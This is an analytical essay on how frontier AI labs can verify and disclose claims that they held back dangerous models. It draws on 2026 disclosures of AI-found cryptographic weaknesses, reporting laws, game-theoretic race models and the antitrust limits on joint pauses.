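| What Lab A reveals | What a verifier gains | What a rival could gain | Who should get it first |
|---|---|---|---|
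| Existence | Something definite to check | Knowledge that it can be done | Regulator |
| Strength | Grounds to judge whether caution made sense | A target, and perhaps a hint about the approach | Regulator and auditor |
| Method | Very little | A recipe | Only defenders who need it |
| Access | The chance to test the model directly | Outputs to train a copy on | Auditor, then firms at risk |

A verifier hardly ever needs the method to judge a restraint claim, so Lab A can usually keep the most dangerous item to itself.

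Staged disclosure means giving information or access to more people in planned steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in 2026. At each step, the lab has to choose what to reveal, to whom, and what will trigger the next step. The trigger is the hardest choice. A fixed date is easy to enforce but may arrive before anyone is ready. A fix or a finished safeguard is a better reason to go ahead, but a fix may never come, and the lab may be the only judge of whether the safeguard works. A rival's release of something similar is also a sensible trigger because there's little left to protect, but it lets the least careful lab set the timing. A lab can combine triggers, for example by publishing when a fix is ready or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

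### How security researchers disclose flaws

Security researchers have used a similar rule for years. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the program's maker and sets a deadline. The maker writes a fix, users install it, and the finder then publishes the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, gives makers 90 days. If they fix the flaw in time, the team normally waits 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days. The CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for such reports, sets a default deadline of 45 days.

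People who find a security flaw keep quiet at first because publishing it before it is fixed would help attackers. They set a deadline because makers used to leave reports unanswered for months or years, and because somebody else may find the same flaw in the meantime. Without a deadline, the maker could delay telling users indefinitely.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that comes close to what a restraint claim needs. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the disclosure deadline expires, but no technical details. This lets the public know that a flaw exists and when to expect the details, without telling attackers more than which product to examine.

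The method works less well for AI capabilities. A software maker can usually fix a flaw in weeks, but nobody can issue a patch that protects against a model that is good at hacking. A weakness in the mathematics behind encryption is even harder to deal with, because every organisation that uses the algorithm has to replace it, and replacing it doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

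### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, issued a statement with two other federal agencies. They said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the faster move the same day, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

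Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Researchers at the two labs had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The labs said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and didn't affect the official US post-quantum standards. They had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop those models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Both labs planned to move their systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

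The government therefore heard first, then some of the firms that would have to act, then the public. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had been briefed and that the matter was serious.

Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected any system in production, so the company could publish without exposing anyone. Outsiders could also check this work, whereas in December they had nothing to run or review. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack takes a few hours against a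 weakened version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up that experts need to review.

### What Britain confirmed

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the strongest public support for the claim. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms currently in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He saw no immediate threat and expected the problem to remain a national security issue rather than a criminal one. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer.

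This establishes for the public that a discovery exists, which is the first part of a restraint claim. An agency with its own cryptographers and no product to sell staked its reputation on calling the discovery "valid". But the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so it did not make the discovery independently. Whitehouse also referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The public has to rely on statements from the American agencies and the two labs to connect the discovery to the labs.

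The confirmation shows very little about how strong the attack is. "No immediate threat" would fit an attack that needs ten times the resources anyone has, or one that needs a billion times as much. It also doesn't show how much of the work the models did, or that the labs have stopped using what they found. The two governments may know much more, and an official with access to the findings could check most of the technical claims. Firms like Cloudflare know less, but enough to decide what to replace. A rival lab or foreign government that wasn't briefed has only the public statements, but it can still conclude that today's AI models are good enough to find such weaknesses, and that looking for them may be worthwhile.

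Outsiders soon inferred more than the labs had said. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA had told operators to remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites. Soghoian describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, worked backwards from those methods and suggested that the secret might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the web relies on. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve was "broken", and noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Neither account has been officially confirmed. But a warning has to specify what to replace before defenders can act on it, and this also shows attackers where to look.

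A lab can sometimes prove how strong an attack is without revealing how it works. The best publicly known attack on an n-bit elliptic curve using ordinary computers takes about 2^(n/2) steps. In a hypothetical case, a lab might find one that takes 2^(n/3). An official could then generate a fresh key on a small 150-bit curve and ask the lab to break it. If the lab has 100,000 chips that each do a billion steps a second, the old attack would take about 12 years and the new one 11 seconds. An answer the same afternoon would prove that the lab has something new without revealing the method. On the 256-bit curves in real use, the new attack would still take the same chips more than 15,000 years, so a cryptographer might call those curves broken even though nobody could yet use the attack to read messages.

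This test would suit a private meeting with a regulator. In public it would give away which kind of cryptography is weak.

### The reported pause

The joint statement didn't mention a pause in research, but reporters heard about one from unnamed sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been talking privately with the government since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it was unclear whether all of them did. The Jerusalem Post published a Reuters story on the pause as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Its sources said that all three had paused, with Google's research at a virtual standstill since November and Anthropic's on hold since October.

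If the sources are right, stopping the research was a bigger sacrifice than any other restraint in the affair, but neither lab mentioned it in the joint statement. Outsiders also don't know what the pause covered. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind many of the new standards. It may have finished that work before October, or the pause may have covered only attacks on systems in use.

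A pause at the NSA's request would also be weak evidence of a lab's own caution, because the reason for it would be at least partly the government's. The request would still suggest that the lab would otherwise have continued, since the agency had no reason to ask for a stop unless it expected the work to go on. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without telling the public. A lab could present such a decision as its own, and customers couldn't tell. Lab A should therefore say whether any government asked for or ordered its delay. If the law forbids it to answer, it should at least not claim credit for the delay.

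Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wants labs to be careful about disclosure without slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination between labs, security agencies and cryptographers, and accepts that defenders sometimes need time before the details become public. But she argues that people trust modern cryptography because researchers have spent decades attacking it in the open. She also argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of labs, so if well-intentioned researchers stop looking, an adversary may make the discovery first. Fortune disclosed alongside the article that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

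The two labs cited her argument in their statement, and their own experience gives it some support, since both found weaknesses separately within a few months. They didn't say whether these were the same weaknesses. Her argument is weaker when the concern is theft, because work that a lab hasn't done can't be stolen. American intelligence officials reportedly feared that China could steal the labs' work. A pause of a few months could help if defenders use it to replace the weak algorithms, even if someone else eventually makes the same discovery. It does less good over the years that a full replacement will take. Under the NCSC's timetable, even the highest-priority British systems have until the end of 2030.

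The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at significant findings, according to The Jerusalem Post. Someone outside the lab could then confirm that a finding existed by a certain date. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it may want to keep a weakness secret for longer than the public would. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in such decisions, and that the government's existing process for weighing secrecy against safety probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

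The biggest gap in the labs' disclosure is that they set no date or condition for telling the public more. Anthropic gives software makers 90 days to fix an ordinary bug. That would be far too short here, but the labs could promise a progress report every six months. They could also name a few outside cryptographers to read the findings in confidence and say publicly whether the labs had described them fairly. Finally, they could file hashes of their notes with a regulator, which would establish the discovery dates without making the notes public.

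### What the law requires labs to report

A lab isn't completely free to choose what it keeps to itself. Three laws cover some unreleased models, though one has yet to take effect.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What a lab must report before release | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | $1 million per violation |
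| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as California; safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 training operations | The European Commission's AI Office, mostly in confidence | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

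SB 53's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public can read the framework but not the quarterly summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. A lab must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but no such report is required for a model it keeps internal.

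Because the threshold is based on compute, a lab could leave a held-back model out of the summaries if training it took fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable the model was.

California's SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model or about how the developer manages that risk. A lab has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The rule could well cover "We held the model back for six months because it was dangerous", but "We had planned to launch in April" is less clearly a statement about risk. The penalty is tiny compared with what a lab might gain. If a false claim is worth $200 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if exposure were certain. The law's protection for staff who report serious dangers may matter more, because it makes exposure likelier and exposure harms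 the lab in other ways.

European fines are much larger. For a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3 per cent would be $600 million, which would deter a bluff worth $200 million if the chance of a fine were above a third. The Commission can impose such fines for false or misleading answers to its formal requests for information, but not merely for misleading the public in a blog post.

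The European rules apply to models that a lab places on the EU market. They probably don't cover a model that a lab uses only internally, although the boundary is uncertain. But if Lab A meant to sell its March model in Europe, it would have had to notify the AI Office before training ended. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also send the AI Office a safety report on each model by the time they put it on sale. They publish summaries only where this helps to reduce serious risks. With a launch planned for 15 April, Lab A should have had a nearly finished report by 8 April. That report would be good evidence that the launch plan was real, since few labs would write a long technical report for a regulator just to support a false claim.

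None of the three laws requires a lab to announce that it has held back a model or paused a training run, or to explain why. The laws can still produce dated records that a verifier may use later, if the agency holding them is willing to look at them.

### A timetable for Lab A

Lab A's March model is dangerous mainly because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The lab wants rivals to learn of its restraint early enough to affect their decisions, but doesn't want to help them catch up.

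| Date | What Lab A discloses | What the regulator and auditor can verify | What affected firms can verify | What rivals and the public can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Registers hashes of the weights, tests, release plan and training log; tells the regulator about the model | The date, and the model itself if they visit | Nothing yet | That Lab A committed to four files that day |
| 20 March | Lets the auditor in; reports the flaws it has found to software makers and registers hashes of the reports | The model's minimum strength; launch preparations | That the flaws are real | How many reports Lab A registered |
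| 8–15 April | Registers the board minutes; announces the hold and the published rule behind it | The decision and the discussion that led to it | Customers can confirm the cancelled launch | That the rule is older than the hold |
| 15 May, then monthly | Publishes the unexplained share of its computing and a short statement from the auditor | Access logs, chip records and samples of the work | Whether their fixes stop the attacks | That the auditor has found no undeclared use so far |
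| 2 August | Opens the flaw reports, 135 days after sending them | That Lab A left nothing important out | That the reports match what they received | That the flaws were real and the reports date from March |
| 1 September | Opens its test results | That the results match those it showed them in March | How the model compares with those already on sale | The same comparison, if they trust the auditor's tests |
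| 15 October | Releases the model; opens the release plan and minutes; the auditor publishes its certificate | That the released model is the March model plus the declared fixes | What the October model can do | The same, along with the planned launch date and the limits of the audit |

The auditor sees the most because it arrives before the decision. Software makers get what they need within three weeks and don't have to know how the model works. A rival has to wait until mid-May for its first evidence that Lab A isn't using the model, and even then it has to trust the auditor. That is slow for a company deciding whether to train its next model, but the monthly statements reveal almost nothing about how to build a model like Lab A's.

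Lab A opens its test results on 1 September because the best public models should be about as strong by then, so a rival would no longer learn from the scores that something new is possible. It could open them in April and make a more convincing case, at the risk of starting the race described earlier. Or it could announce nothing before September, which would keep the secret better but give rivals no reason to slow down.

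If another lab releases an equally strong model in June, Lab A should open its results at once. If a software maker needs a few more weeks to finish a fix, the auditor can approve a short extension and publish the new date. Lab A should put both exceptions in the public register on 1 March, because exceptions added in July might be excuses to publish when it suited the company.

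## How rivals can be expected to respond

Even if Lab A's evidence leaves a rival with no doubt that the March model exists and is unused, the rival may still race. Its choice depends on what it would gain by continuing while Lab A holds back.

### A game between two labs

Suppose Lab A and one rival each decide whether to pause or race without first seeing the other's decision. The table gives the rival's payoffs in arbitrary units. Lab A's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

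| | Lab A pauses | Lab A races |
|---|---|---|
| The rival pauses | 4 | 0 |
| The rival races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival thinks that Lab A will pause with probability q, it expects

- 4q + 0(1 − q) = 4q from pausing
- 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q from racing

Suppose a lab's payoff is 4 if both labs pause, 3 if only its rival pauses, 2 if neither pauses, and 0 if it pauses alone. If q is the probability that its rival pauses, pausing is better when 4q > 2 + q, which means q > 2/3. Economists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Both labs would like to pause together, but each has to be fairly sure that the other will pause.

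Evidence of restraint helps by raising q, the rival's estimate of the probability that Lab A will pause. If that estimate starts at 20 per cent, the odds are 1 to 4. The rival needs odds of 2 to 1, so the evidence must be at least eight times as likely to come from a lab that is pausing as from one that isn't. For example, if a pausing lab would get a clean audit statement 96 per cent of the time, the statement is strong enough if a cheating lab would get one at most 12 per cent of the time.

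A rival needs to predict what Lab A will do next, but most evidence is about what the lab has already done. Access logs that run to 15 May don't stop Lab A from starting a training run on 16 May. So a rival should give extra weight to steps that take a while to undo, such as splitting the chips into pods that are too poorly connected for a large run.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, pausing is still worth 4q, but racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q. The rival would pause only if q were above 2, which is impossible because q is a probability. Even a rival that is certain Lab A has stopped gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so even perfect proof of restraint will not persuade the rival to pause. Lab A gets 0 by holding back, whereas it would have got at least 2 by racing.

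*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines each side's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so any side that pauses alone loses. But the formula leaves out the danger of an accident, and the pessimistic result follows largely from that omission.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest can favour a moratorium when the risk of disaster is taken into account. A player that wins safely gets 1 and a player that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Racing means accepting a safety level of 0.85 instead of 1. If that means a 15 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with 0, even a certain win by racing is worth only 0.85. Two equal players who both pause each expect 1 − W/2, so pausing is better for both whenever the winner's advantage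 is small enough that W is below 0.3.

It is hard to tell whether the real labs are in a stag hunt, where each would pause if its rivals did, or a prisoner's dilemma, where each would keep going even then. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed. A lab in either game might say this, because even a lab that would keep going wants its rivals to pause.

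### What would change the game

To turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, something has to make racing alone less attractive. Suppose that any lab that races expects to lose c through lawsuits, fines or a blocked release. The rival then pauses when

q > 2 − c

If c is 1 or less, no proof is enough to make the rival pause. If c is 1.5, the rival needs to be only 50 per cent sure that Lab A has held back, so proof matters a lot. If c is above 2, the rival pauses whatever Lab A does, so proof doesn't matter.

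A shared danger works differently. Suppose that both labs expect to lose d whenever either of them races, because an accident would hurt them both. The condition becomes

q > 2 / (1 + d)

When d is 2, the threshold is again two thirds. But however large d is, a rival that is sure Lab A will race has no reason to pause, since it would suffer from the accident anyway. In this game, fear of a common disaster can therefore make labs willing to pause together but not alone.

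Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but that liability isn't enough without regulation. One reason liability isn't enough is that a company can't pay more than it owns, so c stops growing once the possible damage exceeds the company's value.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the regulators that three lab leaders had each proposed by July 2026. Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, which would raise c at once. Hassabis prefers a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the government, that would start with voluntary reviews. While its reviews were voluntary, it would do little about a lab that wanted to race. Altman proposes an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and give those that comply access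 to frontier models and markets.

### How a hold can speed a rival up

Lab A's hold can change the payoffs. Proof that the March model exists shows the rival that it is behind. It also shows that such a model is possible, which may be enough to make a doubtful project worth funding.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a simplified race in which volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development. Their position in the race affected their choices. Their general appetite for risk did not significantly predict unsafe choices once the researchers accounted for position and earlier events in the game. Company boards may behave differently from volunteers, but the result suggests that even a cautious company might cut corners after learning that it is losing.

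The hold also leaves customers unserved. Suppose the market for a model like Lab A's is worth $300 million a month, and two sellers would split it equally. If Lab A has already launched, a rival that finishes a month sooner earns an extra $150 million. If Lab A is holding back, the rival earns $300 million for that month. The rival has this incentive whether or not Lab A proves anything, but if Lab A publishes an end date, the rival also learns how long the opportunity will last.

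These effects are weaker when a lab holds back a training run. No one has learned from the run that something new is possible, and customers can keep buying the lab's existing models.

### How a hold can slow a rival down

A rival is under less pressure to rush out a model when no competing product has launched. If Lab A had launched in April, the rival's customers might have started to leave in May, and its managers would have been tempted to cut testing short. The hold gives them time to finish testing, which helps most if the rival had a nearly finished model and was planning to release it early only to keep up.

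A hold can also become a norm that rivals have to meet, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Proof should strengthen this effect, since job candidates can ask a rival why it doesn't publish the same evidence.

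Amodei admits that the method works better for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and that its safety standard is far too low to make up for that. He also worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

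Regulators and courts can use a hold as a precedent. A lab that says a six-month delay would ruin it has a weaker case if a competitor has survived one. In American negligence cases, what other companies do is evidence of reasonable care, though it isn't conclusive. A proven hold could therefore raise c for everyone else, but only after a lawsuit or a new rule, which would take years.

None of these three effects requires a rival to know exactly what the model can do, which supports Lab A's plan to publish its compute accounts months before its test scores.

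### What models of races predict

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more information can make a race more dangerous. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by being less careful. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

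A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than taking risks.

The model has three versions. In one, the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. In another they know only their own, and in the last they know everyone's. When μ is small enough for the teams to cut safety in every version, the chances of disaster are

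- no information: 1 − μ / (en)
- own capability only: 1 − μn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1))
- everyone's capability: 1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

The table applies the model to three cases. Where μ is too large for the formulas above, the figures come from the corresponding formulas for larger μ.

| Case | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
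| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than every team being weak. The exception is the last row, where enmity is low and skill counts for little, and public information is safer than private information, though ignorance is still the safest.

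With public information, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If Lab A could prove that it was far ahead, it could be careful and still stay ahead. But the leading labs are only months apart, so Lab A could prove only a small lead, and would then take more risks.

This is a serious warning about the first two parts of a restraint claim, that the capability existed and how strong it was, but it applies less well to the third, that the lab held it back. In the model, teams get information about capability and choose their safety levels only once, so no team can see a rival slow down and respond. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

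In later models, labs can watch their rivals and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies advance at a fixed speed until each stops for good. Each company weighs how much continuing would raise its future profits against the risk of a disaster that would end them. If another month of work would raise those profits by 3 per cent and carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the company continues. If the chance is 5 per cent, it would rather stop, provided its rival does too.

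If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where this comparison favours stopping. If they find out slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

Partial transparency can backfire, however, because companies that can detect a stop fairly quickly are each tempted to let the other stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that if trust is low, the companies race until disaster in every equilibrium. If trust is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to the end, and faster detection can rule out the immediate stop before still faster detection makes it possible again. A somewhat better audit of Lab A could therefore encourage a rival to wait for confirmation that Lab A has stopped, when it might otherwise have stopped at the same time.

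Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow companies to slow down and start again. Safety research advances at speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a company can develop AI, and the risk depends on how far the leading company is ahead of safety. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of the risk of racing:

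- if λ < (1 − g)(α − β), permanent joint pacing can't last
- if λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable
- if λ > (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The paper works through a case between them, with λ = 0.9, where either outcome is possible. A leader that slows down until a determined rival catches up, and then races again, gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down unilaterally lowers the leader's payoff by only about 1.5 per cent, but that is enough to make racing the better choice.

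In the cooperative outcome, the follower races at full speed until it catches up with the leader, and then both slow down. So if Lab A's rival speeds up during the hold, this doesn't prove that the hold has failed. The real test is whether the rival slows down once it has caught up.

Faster safety research widens the range in which pacing is stable. If the risk is a constant 0.9 and g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the upper boundary falls to 0.4, and all-out racing stops being stable. Lab A might therefore slow its rival more by publishing the safety methods it develops during the delay than by slightly improving its proof.

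The paper also covers companies that can temporarily hide their internal models. If a rival takes time L to notice that a company is racing, the company gains a lead of (1 − g)L. With g at 0.5 and a lag of six months, the lead is three months of full-speed work. For moderate risks, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten it.

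Quick detection matters in the two-lab game too. Suppose both labs in the prisoner's dilemma choose again every month. Each pauses as long as the other does, and races forever once it discovers that the other has raced. A lab that cheats gets 5 a month until the other finds out and 2 a month afterwards, instead of the 4 a month it would get if both kept pausing. If labs value each month's payoff at 90 per cent of the previous month's, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least 11 months. If they value it at 80 per cent, five months is enough. So verification can help even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that the labs choose repeatedly and the evidence arrives quickly.

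All these models assume the players agree about the danger. Real labs may disagree, in which case one could face the payoffs of a stag hunt while its rival faces those of a prisoner's dilemma.

### From one lab's restraint to a shared limit

Lab A probably has more than one serious rival, and the pause can fail if even one of them keeps racing. If two rivals decide independently, each must be 82 per cent likely to pause for there to be a two-thirds chance that both do. With five rivals, each must be 92 per cent likely to pause. This is a strong argument for agreeing on a limit rather than waiting for each lab to follow another's example.

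In September 2026, Amodei set out a path to a shared limit. Anthropic committed to the first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability.

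Rivals responded quickly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". Such statements may raise q a little, but rivals give up nothing by making them, and none included a date or a limit.

In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Besides embedded evaluators, they cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors, and the pace of frontier development in general. He still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

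Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Like Pachocki, they favour perplexity as the measure, and they would base the first threshold on how well humans can monitor the models.

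The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. A rival's decision would depend on these details. The limit does little to raise q if no one checks compliance, and a lab still gains as much by racing alone if there is no penalty.

Some critics doubt that the labs' calls for a slowdown are sincere. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Others argue that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in front. Both complaints are easier to answer if a lab accepts limits that disadvantage it and lets outsiders check that it keeps to them.

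Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised a different objection: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In terms of the game, he thinks q is close to zero for China, an important player. An agreement among American labs would not change that, though it could still slow the race between them. Amodei's third step is meant to deal with the race with China.

### The antitrust obstacle

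A shared limit may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including those between competitors to limit output. A joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

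Safety may not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat a possible catastrophe differently, but a lab that relied on this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then stop work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself, there is little risk because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one lab's failed test still restricts another lab's output. A formal pact is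 the riskiest because a plaintiff would use the promises, notifications, checks and penalties that make it work to prove that it exists.

Lab A can hold back its own model and publish the evidence with little antitrust risk, but it can't safely agree to hold back in exchange for a rival doing the same. Even publicly offering such a deal could draw action from regulators. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts, for using a call with investors to invite its competitor to stop a price war.

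Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, and that they did so mostly on the day of the essay, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also point to a statement that employees of several labs signed in July. They argue that a slowdown gives subscribers less for their money, and they want to represent paying users across the country.

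The plaintiffs object to competitors privately agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for rules. To win, they have to show an agreement, and public statements of support are weak evidence of one. The Supreme Court has held that competitors' similar behaviour isn't enough by itself. The suit may still make executives more careful about endorsing each other's proposals, which would make joint restraint harder to arrange.

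Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. A lab might well need a waiver to negotiate a common limit on progress, but it can improve its own safeguards or prove its own restraint without one, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

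Regulators could reduce the uncertainty without an exemption. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier request from Anthropic for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the FTC announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. But guidance wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

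A law that required labs to stop at stated capability thresholds would solve more of the problem. It would largely remove the antitrust objection, because companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring. It would also make racing alone less profitable, which would give labs a reason to care about each other's proof of restraint. Felstead sees no sign that Congress is about to pass such a law.

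## Delays from 2019 to 2025 and what rivals did

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, Anthropic released Claude, and Google announced that developers would get access to its language model PaLM. By then OpenAI had held GPT-4 for about seven months, and Anthropic had held a version of Claude for most of a year. The dates alone could mean that the companies were racing, that each had been waiting for the others, or that they all happened to be ready at once.

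### A test for each case

To find out whether one lab's delay changed what a rival did, a verifier can ask the same five questions each time:

1. When was the capability ready?
2. When did the lab release it?
3. When did a rival match it?
4. Did the rival's date depart from its earlier plan?
5. What evidence links that change to the delay?

The first three answers are dates, and matching dates can't show that one lab affected another. Competing labs buy the same chips, read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they tend to reach similar results at similar times. If a rival releases a model as strong as Lab A's on 1 August, it slowed down by two months if it had planned to launch on 1 June, but sped up by two months if it had planned to launch on 1 October. Even a real delay might come from a failed training run, so the verifier also needs a message, a witness or a public explanation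 that connects the change to Lab A.

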